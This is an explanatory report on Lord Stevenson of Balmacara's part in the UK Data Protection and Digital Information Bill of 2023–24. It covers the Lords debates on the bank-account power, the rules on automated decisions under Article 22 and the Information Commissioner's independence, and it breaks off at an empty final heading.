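# Lord Stevenson of Balmacara and the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill of 2023–24

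## The bill, its passage through the Lords and Stevenson's part in it

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was a Conservative government's attempt to loosen UK data protection law after Brexit. It reached the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament, in December 2023 and fell in May 2024, when Parliament closed for a general election. The Labour government that followed replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act). Lord (Wilf) Stevenson of Balmacara, a former adviser to Gordon Brown, has sat in the Lords for Labour since 2010 and has worked on data and online safety law since at least 2017. He said very little about the 2023–24 bill on the floor of the House before it fell, and gave his general verdict on it in a speech six months later.

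Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Its main text is the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, which the Data Protection Act 2018 supplements. An organisation needs a lawful ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent. Purpose limitation bars it from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected the data. People can make a subject access request to get a copy of what an organisation holds on them. Special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, has extra protection. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, that significantly affect a person. The regulator is the Information Commissioner, whose office is known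 as the ICO.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, went through the bill's five parts in a speech recorded in *Second Reading* on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes Hansard (the official report of debates).

- Part 1 would have amended the UK GDPR and the 2018 Act. Organisations would have had to keep records of their data use, assess its risks and appoint a senior person to answer for it only where that use was likely to pose a high risk to people. The changes to Article 22 and to the research rules were also here.
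- Part 2 covered digital identity services, which let people prove who they are without paper documents.
- Part 3 would have extended the model of open banking, in which customers let other firms use their bank data, to other industries.
- Part 4 dealt with nuisance calls and other electronic marketing, and with data in health, social care, policing and security.
- Part 5 would have turned the Information Commissioner into a board-led Information Commission.

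Camrose put the benefit to the economy at £10.6 billion over ten years, more than double the government's estimate when it introduced the bill that spring, and expected small and micro-businesses to save about £90 million a year in compliance costs. But Lord Clement-Jones, closing for the Liberal Democrats, noted that every speaker had raised concerns, according to the summary of the debate in Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. Many worried about "adequacy", the EU's finding that British law protects personal data well enough for it to flow freely from the EU to the UK. If Britain lost that status because of the bill, firms trading with Europe would face new costs, which could reduce or wipe out the promised savings.

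### From the first version to prorogation

Saunders, in *The Lords get their teeth into the DPDI Bill*, traces the bill to a first version from July 2022, which the government put on hold that September after Liz Truss became Conservative leader. Ministers withdrew that version on 8 March 2023 and introduced a replacement the same day.

In November 2023 the replacement bill reached its Report stage in the Commons, when the whole House considers amendments after a committee has examined a bill line by line. Ministers tabled some 260 amendments, about 150 pages of text. These included a new power over bank accounts, which no Commons committee had therefore examined. Lord Bassam of Brighton, for Labour, called the late changes "an affront to our parliamentary system".

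The Lords debated the bill's principles at Second Reading on 19 December 2023. The bill then spent seven days in Grand Committee, on 20, 25 and 27 March and 15, 17, 22 and 24 April 2024. A Grand Committee sits outside the main chamber and goes through a bill clause by clause, but it cannot vote. An amendment passes there only if nobody objects, so peers usually withdraw theirs after the minister has replied and bring the important ones back at Report. The bill did not reach Report before the session ended. UK Parliament's *Lords concludes detailed check of Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024) records that prorogation, the formal end of the session, came on 24 May, ahead of the election of 4 July. The Lords therefore never voted on any of the disputed provisions, and nobody can say which of Labour's amendments would have passed.

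### Stevenson's earlier work on data law

Stevenson came to data protection through the last big reform, the Data Protection Bill of 2017–18, which became the 2018 Act. It replaced a 1998 law and, as UK Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017) explains, responded to changes in European data protection law. His only official post at the time was opposition whip, a party manager, but in practice he was Labour's lead on the bill. News Media Association's *Lord Black* describes him as leading the Opposition's response at Second Reading in October 2017, and *Data Protection Bill 2017*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, puts him first in its list of Labour's team.

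He thought that bill was too timid. In the debate, covered in The Register's *Concerns raised about privacy, GDPR as Lords peer over Data Protection Bill* (2017), he asked for a "far more ambitious set of regulatory structures for data capitalism". He argued that big technology companies were media businesses whose market value depended on the data they gathered, and that they had got away with posing as neutral platforms for too long.

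The following year, with the bill in the Commons, Stevenson warned in *We can't let Ministers play fast and loose with UK data protection* against letting ministers make regulations without proper scrutiny. He was objecting to delegated powers, which allow ministers to change the law by regulations that Parliament can reject but not normally amend. Labour made the same complaint about the 2023–24 bill. Bassam counted more than 40 proposed sets of regulations in it, and the party followed the advice of the Lords committee that reviews delegated powers by tabling amendments to remove two of them from Part 1.

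Stevenson has also claimed a share of the credit for creating the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on data and AI. When the government announced the board in November 2018, he told the Lords that the centre "came out of amendments we proposed" to the 2017–18 bill (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*). This is his own party's account, and it is probably incomplete, since the 2017 Conservative manifesto had already promised a commission on data use and ethics.

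The Online Safety Bill, which made internet companies answerable to the regulator Ofcom for harmful material, took far more of his time. He joined the committee of both Houses that examined the draft in July 2021. Once the bill was in the Lords, he tabled its first amendment, a new clause setting out the purposes of the Act. A Liberal Democrat, a Conservative and the crossbencher (a peer of no party) Baroness Kidron co-signed it. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* gives the text. At a later stage the minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, tabled his own introductory clause. Another list of amendments, also titled *Online Safety Bill* and published by UK Parliament, shows that Stevenson signed that too. The government's clause differed from his, but he had got ministers to put a statement of purpose at the start of the bill without needing to defeat them.

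### Who spoke for Labour in 2023–24

Stevenson was on Labour's frontbench, as one of its official spokespeople, throughout the bill's time in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* gives his post as Shadow Spokesperson for Science, Innovation and Technology from 21 February 2023 to 5 July 2024. He had previously covered digital, culture, media and sport from May 2020 to January 2021 and again from October 2022. But he shared the science and technology title with Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who handled this bill for Labour. She held the title from 27 October 2023 until the election, according to UK Parliament's *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*. After the election she became a minister in the department responsible for the bill's successor.

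Jones was ill on the day of the Second Reading, so Lord Knight of Weymouth opened for Labour instead. Knight told the House that he had drawn partly on Bassam's drafts and partly on his own thoughts, and that he would be returning to the backbenches, where members speak for themselves. Bassam closed the debate. In Grand Committee, Jones's name appears on Labour's proposals. Stevenson signed none of the first 75 amendments in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. Baroness Sherlock led for Labour on the bank-account power.

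Stevenson may have done more in private. In November 2024 Jones, by then the minister, spoke of having belonged to "my noble friend Lord Stevenson's gang", which had been working on these questions for some time. That fits Stevenson's habit of working across parties, but it doesn't link him to any particular decision on this bill.

### The bank-account power and Stevenson's two interventions

Stevenson spoke briefly on the bill on 24 April 2024, the last day of Grand Committee. The subject was Schedule 11, which would have let the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) send a bank an "account information notice". The bank would then have searched for accounts into which the department paid a benefit, including joint accounts, and passed on details of those that matched criteria the department had set. The usual example was savings above the limit for the benefit, and another was time spent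 abroad. The department would not have needed to suspect anyone first. Officials would have reviewed any match, and the minister, Viscount Younger of Leckie, said that a human would always be involved in the decision that followed.

Younger argued, in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), that fraud and error had led to £8.3 billion in benefit overpayments in 2022–23, and that the tax authority, HMRC, already had similar powers. He insisted that this was data gathering and that calling it surveillance caused needless worry. He said officials would not see how claimants spent their money.

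Sherlock had opened the debate by saying that ministers were taking powers of "astonishing breadth" to search the accounts of tens of millions of people, most of whom had done nothing wrong. She read the schedule as allowing any criteria that bore on eligibility, and asked whether the department could, for example, ask banks to look for signs that a single parent was living with someone. The schedule did not limit notices to banks. Younger said that banks and financial institutions would come first, and that housing or childcare providers might follow if Parliament approved.

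The most damaging criticism came from Lord Anderson of Ipswich, a crossbencher whose reports for the Home Office had informed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Anderson had found that the HMRC power ministers cited covered only tightly defined items, such as payments made by an employer. He also rejected the distinction between gathering data and surveillance. On his reading, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, applies as soon as a machine collects the data in bulk, whether or not an official looks at it. If that is right, Younger's promise of human review did not answer the objection, because the review would come after the data had been collected. Younger undertook to take the point back to the department's lawyers. Knight had quoted the Information Commissioner in December as accepting the measure's aim but not yet having seen enough evidence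 that it was proportionate.

Much therefore depended on the code of practice that would govern the notices. The bill said only that the government "may" issue one. Sherlock wanted to change this to "must", and to add a vote in both Houses on the text and a yearly report to Parliament on how the department used the power. Anderson asked whether peers would see a draft before Report stage. Younger could not guarantee it and expected the code in the summer.

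Stevenson asked Younger to do what he could to ensure that the House did not begin Report without at least an early draft of the code, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a compilation of Stevenson's speeches on several bills. Younger would not commit. Stevenson then offered help, saying that if ministers showed peers early drafts, the peers could reassure Younger that he was on the right track. Younger thanked him for his tone and moved on. Parliament closed a month later, before the code was due.

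Those two interventions total 227 words. Parallel Parliament's *Bill Debates during the 2019-2024 Parliament* credits him with 454 words on the bill, exactly twice as many, so the site probably counted them twice and he probably said nothing else on it. It also credits him with 147,570 words on the Online Safety Act. In April 2024 he asked for a chance to read the code, but he did not say whether he thought the power itself was acceptable.

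### His verdict after the bill had fallen

He answered that question on 19 November 2024, at the Lords Second Reading of Labour's replacement. He was by then a backbencher on the government side. In the speech, which is in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), he was glad that some of the previous bill's "more egregious measures" had gone, and he named two of them. One was the access to bank account details. (Labour has since returned to that idea in a separate law, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025.)

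The bill would also have changed the rules on direct marketing during elections. The rules on electronic marketing restrict unsolicited emails, texts and calls, and the ICO applies them to political parties as well as to shops. The bill would have given the Secretary of State a delegated power to exempt messages sent for the purposes of "democratic engagement". Camrose did not mention this power when he opened the debate in December 2023. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, thought that it might "invite abuse". Bassam said that the public had opposed the idea in consultation, and questioned why ministers were changing the rules so late. He was only partly right about the timing, because the power was older than the November amendments. UK Parliament lists a minister's letter about it, as clause 83, from the Commons committee stage earlier in 2023. The objection to the power's substance was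 stronger, because a minister, whose own party fights elections, could have used regulations that Parliament could not normally amend to relax the rules on how parties contact voters.

Stevenson ended the speech by quoting words Knight had used at the Second Reading of the 2023–24 bill and earlier, in 2017. Knight's aim was to "power the economy and innovation with data" while protecting people and society "from exploitation by those who hold our data". Stevenson called this a vision still to be realised and was worried that Labour's own bill would not achieve it either.

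That bill received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 19 June 2025 and became the 2025 Act. Some provisions took effect at once, and ministers have brought others into force in stages. The main changes to data protection law began to apply on 5 February 2026.

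## How the bill would have changed the rules on automated decisions

Clause 14 of the bill would have replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which banned most solely automated decisions with significant effects. Organisations could have made such decisions if they offered certain safeguards. A ban would have remained mainly for decisions that used special category data. Peers from several parties tried to change the clause in March 2024 but won no changes to the text. Labour kept the same basic change in the 2025 Act. Stevenson took no part in the March debates. In November 2024 he asked for broader legislation on AI, but he does not seem to have said whether he would have kept the ban.

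### Article 22 and its replacement

Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that had a legal or "similarly significant" effect on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions were decisions that were necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation had to offer protections, such as a way to have a human review the decision. The exceptions were narrower for special category data.

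Clause 14 would have put four new articles in its place, with matching sections for law enforcement bodies in the 2018 Act.

- Article 22A defined a solely automated decision by its lack of "meaningful human involvement" and kept the existing test of significance. In judging whether a human's part was meaningful, an organisation had to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means evaluating a person by automated processing of their data.
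- Article 22B kept a ban for special category data. To get round it, an organisation needed the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract that made the decision necessary or a law that required or authorised it.
- Article 22C listed the safeguards. The organisation had to give people information about significant decisions taken about them, let them make representations, let them get a human to intervene, and let them contest the result.
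- Article 22D gave ministers delegated powers. They could make regulations on which cases counted as having meaningful human involvement and which decisions counted as significant, and they could add to or vary the safeguards. Both Houses would have had to approve the regulations.

Many harmful decisions use no special category data. Clement-Jones gave two examples on 25 March, according to Parallel Parliament. One was the algorithm that graded A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, in 2020. The other was SyRI, a Dutch system that used ordinary information such as household water consumption to accuse people of benefit fraud.

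### A rejected job application

Suppose a retailer uses a model to score job applicants on their qualifications, work history and test answers. The model rejects everyone below a cut-off, and nobody at the company reads those applications.

Under the old Article 22, the retailer had to fit its automated rejection into one of the exceptions. No law authorised such rejections. Consent was doubtful, because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. That left the contract exception, for which the retailer had to show that automation was necessary for hiring people and not just cheaper. If it could not, the rejection was unlawful whether or not the applicant complained. Clement-Jones told peers that EU law does not allow solely automated decisions in employment at all. He overstated this, since the EU's regulation has the same contract exception, but he was right that the bill would have made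 such decisions much easier.

Under the bill, the retailer would not have needed an exception, though it would still have needed a lawful ground for using the data, and equality law would still have applied. It would have had to tell the applicant about the decision and give her a way to challenge it and get a human to review it, but the rejection would have stood unless she acted.

The answer changes if she mentioned a disability on the form and the model used that fact. Disability is health data, so Article 22B would have applied and the retailer would probably have needed her explicit consent. A harder case is a model that uses no health data but marks people down for long gaps in employment, which often come from illness. Kidron raised this kind of problem on 27 March, asking how people would use their rights when an organisation had inferred something important about them from their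 neighbourhood, shopping habits or search results.

The 2025 Act has much the same effect as the bill would have had. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the Act gives employers more scope to automate if they put proper protections in place, with stricter rules for special category data. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026. If the model rejected the applicant in January 2026, the old Article 22 applies.

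### How much a human must do

Much of the debate on 25 March was about the human role in automated decisions. If a person's quick glance at an automated score were enough to make a decision count as human, any organisation could avoid the safeguards by adding that step.

Labour's Amendment 40, published in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Amendments*, would have required a reviewer with the necessary competence and training, the authority to alter the decision and an "analytical understanding of the data". Camrose replied that what counted as meaningful human involvement would vary with the case, and that ministers could settle it by regulations under Article 22D, but he said a "cursory or rubber-stamping exercise" would not be enough.

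Bassam thought that this last remark "gave the game away", but he seems to have misunderstood it. According to Camrose, a rubber-stamped decision still counted as solely automated, so the person affected would have had the safeguards. But this was only a minister's explanation, and it would not have stopped a later minister from using Article 22D to set a lower standard.

Other amendments would have extended the safeguards to decisions that a machine had influenced but not made. Labour wanted to cover decisions based "solely or partly" on automation. Clement-Jones proposed a more exact test for public authorities. The safeguards would have applied if the decision-maker considered an automated output and might have decided differently without it, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments*. The government had rejected a similar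 idea in the Commons, saying that partly automated decisions already have meaningful human involvement, according to Connected by Data. That is true by definition under Article 22A, but an official can think carefully about a case and still be misled by a wrong risk score.

Labour also asked for a right to a personalised explanation of an automated decision. Bassam relied on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. Legal analysis for the institute had found that the generic explanations given under existing law were not enough for people to understand how a decision had affected them. Camrose said that Article 22C already required organisations to provide information about decisions. But people who are told that a decision has happened may learn very little about the reasons for it. In 2025 the EU's highest court took a view closer to Labour's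 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, confirming that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of a decision's logic and results.

Camrose gave a similar answer to Amendment 41, Labour's proposed ban on decisions whose data processing breached the Equality Act 2010. He said the Act already prohibited them. His argument was stronger this time, because the amendment would mostly have repeated existing law.

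### Whether ministers could weaken the safeguards

The debate of 27 March turned to Article 22D, which allowed regulations "adding or varying safeguards". The department had told the Lords committee on delegated powers that this power did not extend to removing the safeguards in Article 22C, and so could not weaken people's protection. The committee was not convinced, and Jones agreed with the committee, arguing that to "vary" a safeguard can mean reducing it as well as improving it.

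Her Amendments 58 and 73 would have ruled out any regulations that reduced the protection, the first for organisations in general and the second for law enforcement. Camrose repeated that ministers could not remove the original safeguards. When Jones pressed him, he accepted that varying them risked diminishing them, said that this was not the intention, and promised to keep looking for a way to meet the concern. This was the closest Labour came to winning a concession on clause 14. His answer also makes the amendments hard to argue against, because a government that did not intend to reduce the safeguards would have lost little by accepting a ban on doing so.

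Kidron's Amendment 57 would have applied the same principle to children's data, and Jones, Clement-Jones and the Conservative Baroness Harding of Winscombe signed it. Her earlier Amendment 46 would have banned solely automated significant decisions about children unless the decision was in the child's best interests. Camrose agreed with her aim. He said that a school would have to tell a child about such a decision and the reasons for it, and that the child and parent could ask for a human review. In response to Amendment 57, he pointed to a separate clause that required ministers to consult the Information Commissioner before making regulations. Consultation was a much weaker protection than the one Kidron wanted, because a minister could still have gone ahead against the Commissioner's advice.

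Labour's Amendment 59 set out ten principles for the workplace, including that workers should know when an algorithmic system is in use, be consulted before their employer introduces one that may significantly affect them, and have a right to a written explanation of decisions. Camrose thought existing employment, equality, human rights and data protection law was enough.

Amendment 59 was weaker than its list of principles suggests. Ministers would only have had to "have regard to" the principles when they made regulations on automated decisions, and employers would have had no new duties until ministers made them. Jones herself, speaking about children in the same debate, called having regard to an issue "a poor substitute" for putting rights into the bill, and by that standard the amendment would not have helped the rejected job applicant much.

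### The call to delete the clause

Clement-Jones wanted to remove clause 14 from the bill, and the Conservative Lord Kamall signed the notice opposing the clause. According to the debate in Parallel Parliament, Clement-Jones thought the safeguards inadequate because they left it to individuals to complain and organisations did not have to provide any of them before making the decision. The bill also set no timescales for giving information or hearing a challenge, and ministers could change the safeguards later.

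Harding also wanted the clause removed, although she supported automated decisions and thought the looser rules might be right. She objected that too few people in either House had examined a change of this size. Kidron was not against the technology either, and gave the example of a model trained on thousands of lung scans that helps a doctor spot tumours.

Camrose maintained throughout that the reforms clarified the law "without watering down any of the protections for data subjects". He argued that the existing rules were so uncertain that organisations avoided useful technology, and that clearer rules would lead to safer and wider use. He also wanted the law to be less prescriptive about process and to focus on outcomes. Harding asked how being less prescriptive could make people safer, and Camrose replied that organisations would take more responsibility for their results. When Jones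 asked where the bill listed the outcomes, Camrose said there was no single list.

Kidron answered that "safeguards do not constitute a right". She said that people had lost the right not to be subject to an automated decision, and that the government must have known this, since it had kept stricter rules for special category data. She argued that this data would not have needed stricter rules if the safeguards in Article 22C were good enough. Camrose said that people could still object to solely automated decisions, and that the right had never been absolute.

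Both of them were partly right. Clause 14 would have changed fairly little for a decision that already fell within one of the old exceptions, because the organisation already had to offer human review. For a decision outside the exceptions, the person would have lost the protection of a ban and gained a chance to complain afterwards. Kidron perhaps went too far in treating the safeguards as no right at all, because a legal entitlement to contest a decision is a kind of right. But it is weaker than the old protection, and it does not help someone who does not know about it or has no time to pursue it. Official descriptions of the 2025 Act, which makes the same switch, support her on the main point. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the government has called the new rules a "more permissive framework". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*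 quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

According to Clement-Jones, the government's impact assessment estimated that the AI and machine learning changes would reduce compliance costs by about £7.3 million, or about 2.5 per cent of the £295 million reduction expected from the whole bill. The small saving suggests that Article 22 had not been a large administrative burden, but it does not measure the productivity gains that Camrose argued would come from more automation. Clement-Jones also said that the government had produced no evidence that the ban was failing to work as intended.

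He withdrew his lead amendment at the end of the debate, and nobody moved the others apart from two technical ones by Camrose. Clause 14 stayed in the bill with its main provisions unchanged.

### What Stevenson asked for

Labour's replacement bill also rewrote Article 22, in clause 80, and peers objected again. Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers* called the change perhaps the most contentious in the bill, and Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, recalled Clement-Jones saying that it "won't wash". The minister defending the bill was Jones, who had tabled Amendments 58 and 73 while Labour was in opposition.

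Stevenson came at the subject from the side of AI regulation. In his Second Reading speech of 19 November 2024, in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), he said that the country had moved into the age of AI without a bill to deal with it. He then took up a list of gaps that the Ada Lovelace Institute had identified:

- Regulators have inconsistent powers.
- Some areas have no regulator to enforce AI principles, such as recruitment and employment, and responsibility for others, such as policing, is spread across several bodies.
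- Developers of AI systems have no obligations aimed at them.
- People's means of redress vary greatly or do not exist when things go wrong, "as they will", Stevenson added.

Two of these directly affect the rejected job applicant. Data protection law may give her a right to contest the decision, but no regulator is specifically responsible for AI in recruitment, and she may have no practical way to get the decision corrected.

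Stevenson also asked whether the bill could begin to put into law the Bletchley Declaration, a statement governments had agreed at the AI summit Britain hosted in November 2023. He quoted its list of matters to address, which includes transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, "appropriate human oversight" and the mitigation of bias. He thought it unwise to delay, even though the detailed approach still needed work and consultation.

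The declaration whose words Stevenson proposed copying into the bill is not legally binding and does not define how much human oversight is appropriate. Adding them would have been what he called "a major statement of intent", but peers would still have had to settle the questions they had argued over in March. Stevenson did not say, for example, whether a recruiter would have to read every rejected application or only those of people who complained.

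Jones replied that the government would bring in legislation for the companies developing the most powerful AI systems, after working with industry, civil society and experts. She gave no date. Her answer partly addressed the point about developers but did not cover recruitment, policing or redress, because a retailer that buys a scoring model, for example, is not developing a powerful AI system.

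In Committee that December, Stevenson doubted that ministers were willing to deal with AI in this bill, and asked for at least a promise to legislate "within a very short period". He also co-signed Kidron's Amendment 137, on a code of practice to protect children in their dealings with AI. He asked for a meeting at which peers could set out their red lines.

Stevenson does not appear to have spoken on clause 80. His speeches on the bill were mainly about health data, children and copyright. At the end of the bill's time in the Lords, the minister Lord Vallance of Balham thanked Baroness Freeman of Steventon, Clement-Jones, Lord Markham and Camrose for discussing automated decisions, but not Stevenson. Stevenson supported human oversight and better redress, so he probably shared some of the concern about losing Article 22. This is an inference, and he could have held those views and still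 accepted wider automation with strong safeguards.

### The rule now in force

An organisation in Britain may now generally make significant decisions solely by automated means if it provides the Article 22C safeguards. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use special category data. Data protection law also requires an impact assessment where the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) mentions this duty in connection with recruitment.

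The regulator, the ICO, has not yet finalised its guidance on the new law. On 31 March 2026 it published a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which explains how to tell whether a decision falls under Article 22A, when the restrictions apply and which safeguards an organisation must provide. It issued a report on automated recruitment the same day. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May. The previous guidance stays available until the new version is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

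The Information Commission, which took over the ICO's work on 30 September 2026, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It is also preparing a statutory code on the subject, for which it asked firms to submit evidence by 20 November on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the topics include who counts as the controller, the organisation legally responsible for how a system uses personal data. Kidron had raised a similar problem in March 2024, when she asked why a school should have to explain an automated decision about a pupil if a technology company was processing the data. Camrose told her only that the duty might fall on either.

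## The independence and powers of the Information Commissioner

The bill would have replaced the Information Commissioner, a single office-holder, with a board largely chosen by ministers. It would also have required the regulator to consider innovation and competition, and let ministers publish priorities for it to take into account. Ministers had wanted a veto over the regulator's codes of practice but dropped the idea before the bill reached the Lords. Critics feared for the regulator's independence and for the free flow of data from the EU. Stevenson's complaint, made in November 2024 about Labour's replacement bill, was instead that the regulator was too weak for the age of AI.

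### From one Commissioner to a board

The ICO was a "corporation sole", meaning that one person, the Commissioner, held all its statutory powers. Schedule 15 of the bill would have moved those powers to an Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members would have shared responsibility for decisions. In a letter to peers, Camrose (2024) said that the Commission could set up committees of outside experts, for example on biometrics.

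Ministers would have had their most direct influence through appointments. The Secretary of State would have chosen the non-executive members and recommended a chair to the King. Governments already had similar influence over the single Commissioner, whom the monarch appointed on their advice. According to Open Rights Group's *The ICO Isn’t Working and How Parliament Can Fix It* (2024), ministers presented their choice of a new Commissioner in 2021 as the first step in their data reforms. MPs from several parties accused them of wanting someone who shared their policy views.

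A board makes it harder to capture the regulator with one appointment, but a government that stays in office for several years can still fill the board with sympathetic members. The bill required ministers to appoint on merit after an open competition, and they could not have dismissed the chair without a vote in both Houses. Clement-Jones wanted to take the choice away from ministers. His amendments, as listed by UK Parliament, would have given the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee a role that Schedule 15 gave to the Secretary of State. Open Rights Group wanted a committee to control the regulator's budget too.

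### Duties, priorities and codes

Clause 31 made it the regulator's main objective to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in its use. It also listed other things to consider, including innovation, competition, the fight against crime and national security. A 2015 law already required the regulator to consider economic growth. A minister could not have used the clause to give orders, and the Commissioner would have decided which items were relevant to a given case. But a company facing a fine could have argued that the regulator had not considered innovation enough.

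Clause 32 would have given the government more direct influence by letting the Secretary of State publish a statement of its strategic priorities for data protection. The Commission would have had to "have regard" to the statement and explain how it would do so. If the statement had put investment in AI first, the Commission would have had to consider that when planning its guidance on automated decisions, but not when deciding whether to fine a particular retailer, because the duty would not have applied to individual cases or investigations. Either House could have rejected a draft statement.

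Clauses 33 to 35 dealt with codes of practice, which explain in detail how organisations should follow the law and which courts must take into account. The version of the bill introduced in March 2023 required the Secretary of State to approve a code before it went to Parliament, so a minister could have blocked one that the government or an industry disliked. The government replaced this veto in the November 2023 amendments. In the Lords text, ministers could only recommend changes, and the regulator could decline them if it gave reasons. The regulator would also have had to consult a panel on each code and assess the code's likely impact.

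John Whittingdale, the minister in the Commons, said that the government had listened to concerns about the veto's perceived effect on independence. The change was a substantial concession. A regulator may still hesitate to reject a recommendation from the minister who appoints most of its board, but it would have made the final decision on the code before the code reached Parliament.

### The Commissioner and his critics

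Whittingdale argued that the new framework was needed because the law gave the Commissioner no clear set of objectives. He told a Commons committee that the ICO's work now affected many other areas, and that the framework would make its duties clearer to the Commissioner, businesses and the public (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2023). The government also wanted the regulator to account for its work, so clause 43 required it to report each year on its investigations, how long they took and which enforcement powers it had used.

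John Edwards, the Commissioner at the time, agreed with most of this. In a response the ICO published shortly before the Lords committee stage, he said the bill would let his office continue as a "trusted, fair and independent regulator". His main remaining objection was that he would lose his existing power to list kinds of data use that always required a risk assessment, such as profiling children. The bill would have let him publish examples only as guidance, which organisations could ignore and might use to challenge his enforcement. He proposed restoring the power and making his list subject to Parliament's approval. He also thought the bank-account power was too loosely drafted.

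Laura Irvine, a lawyer who gave evidence to the Commons committee in May 2023, when the veto over codes was still in the bill, was surprised that Edwards did not share her worries about independence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2023). Open Rights Group was more suspicious, noting that Edwards owed his job to the 2021 appointment and that his views matched the government's, though it accepted that correlation does not prove causation. His criticisms of the bill are evidence against this suspicion, but they don't settle whether the new powers were safe, since a later Commissioner might have been easier to pressure.

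Open Rights Group argued that clause 31 would pressure the regulator into condoning breaches of the law when other interests were at stake. This seems overstated, because data protection remained the main objective and the other duties were only to consider things. Its evidence on enforcement was stronger. In 2021–22 the ICO received more than 40,000 complaints from the public. It issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR and four fines, worth £633,000 in total. (Another passage in the briefing puts the total at £183,000.)

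Baroness Young of Old Scone, a Labour backbencher who used to run the Environment Agency, also thought that record poor. She said at Second Reading that if her old agency had produced so few notices, prosecutions and fines, she would have thought she "had gone to sleep somewhere along the line" (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate*, 2023). She entirely approved of replacing the Commissioner with a commission. But in her experience governments set up watchdogs, act surprised when they bark, "and go and buy a muzzle", and she wanted the commission to have a clear statutory objective and to stay at arm's length from ministers even in a crisis.

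Labour's frontbench was milder. At the Commons committee in May 2023, Stephanie Peacock said that the importance of an independent regulator "cannot be overstated", but Labour accepted the new duties, which she thought reflected the regulator's task "fairly and accurately". Whittingdale called this "slightly qualified support". But Labour voted to make the ICO consider people affected by automated decisions as well as those whose data an organisation holds. The Conservatives defeated the proposal by nine votes to six, according to Parallel Parliament (2023).

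In the Lords committee on 17 April 2024, Jones took a similar position on complaints. Clause 45 would have let the regulator refuse a complaint from someone who had not first complained to the organisation and given it 45 days to respond. Clement-Jones wanted to delete the clause, but Jones was content with it on balance. She worried mainly that the regulator could also refuse "vexatious" complaints and might turn people away for being distressed or angry.

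Kidron, who chairs the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, also supported his proposal to let public interest groups complain without a named person's authorisation. According to Parallel Parliament's record, she said the charity's submissions had led to about 40 ICO investigations, but the ICO did not have to reply or report its findings because the submissions were not formal complaints. Camrose answered that the ICO already looked into concerns raised by such groups, and gave the example of live facial recognition at King's Cross. His answer addressed whether the ICO could investigate, but not Kidron's concern that it did not have to reply to the charity.

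### Why the EU cared

EU law requires the European Commission, when it assesses another country's adequacy, to consider whether that country has an independent regulator that works effectively and can enforce the rules. Legal rights are of little use to someone in France whose data is in Britain if the regulator is afraid to enforce them against the British government, which may itself be misusing the data. Clement-Jones tried to add a similar test to Britain's own rules for judging other countries, in Amendment 111 of UK Parliament's *Fourth Marshalled List of Amendments*.

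On 8 March 2024 the chair of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee told the European Commission in a letter that the bill threatened the ICO's independence and therefore the UK's data adequacy status. Open Rights Group, which reported the letter, said that losing adequacy would cost British businesses more than £1.2 billion in administration alone.

In his letter to peers of 24 April 2024, Camrose argued that the danger to adequacy was small. Most of the experts he quoted expected adequacy to survive, and Edwards said that any risk came from "political machinations rather than … principled analysis". Peers had also asked for the critics' views, but Camrose covered civil society groups in a few lines and called their claims inaccurate.

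Two of its own sources were less reassuring about the courts. Eleonor Duhs, a data lawyer, expected the European Commission to do all it could to keep data flowing, but cautioned that the EU's Court of Justice might examine the ICO reforms if someone brought a challenge. Academics at the LSE and Maynooth University also thought renewal was likely but that a court case could still upset it. A legal challenge was probably the more serious risk, because the court has twice struck down the European Commission's data agreements with the United States. The European Commission renewed Britain's adequacy in December 2025, but by then the 2025 Act had replaced the bill, so the decision doesn't show how the bill would have fared.

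### Stevenson's "third leg"

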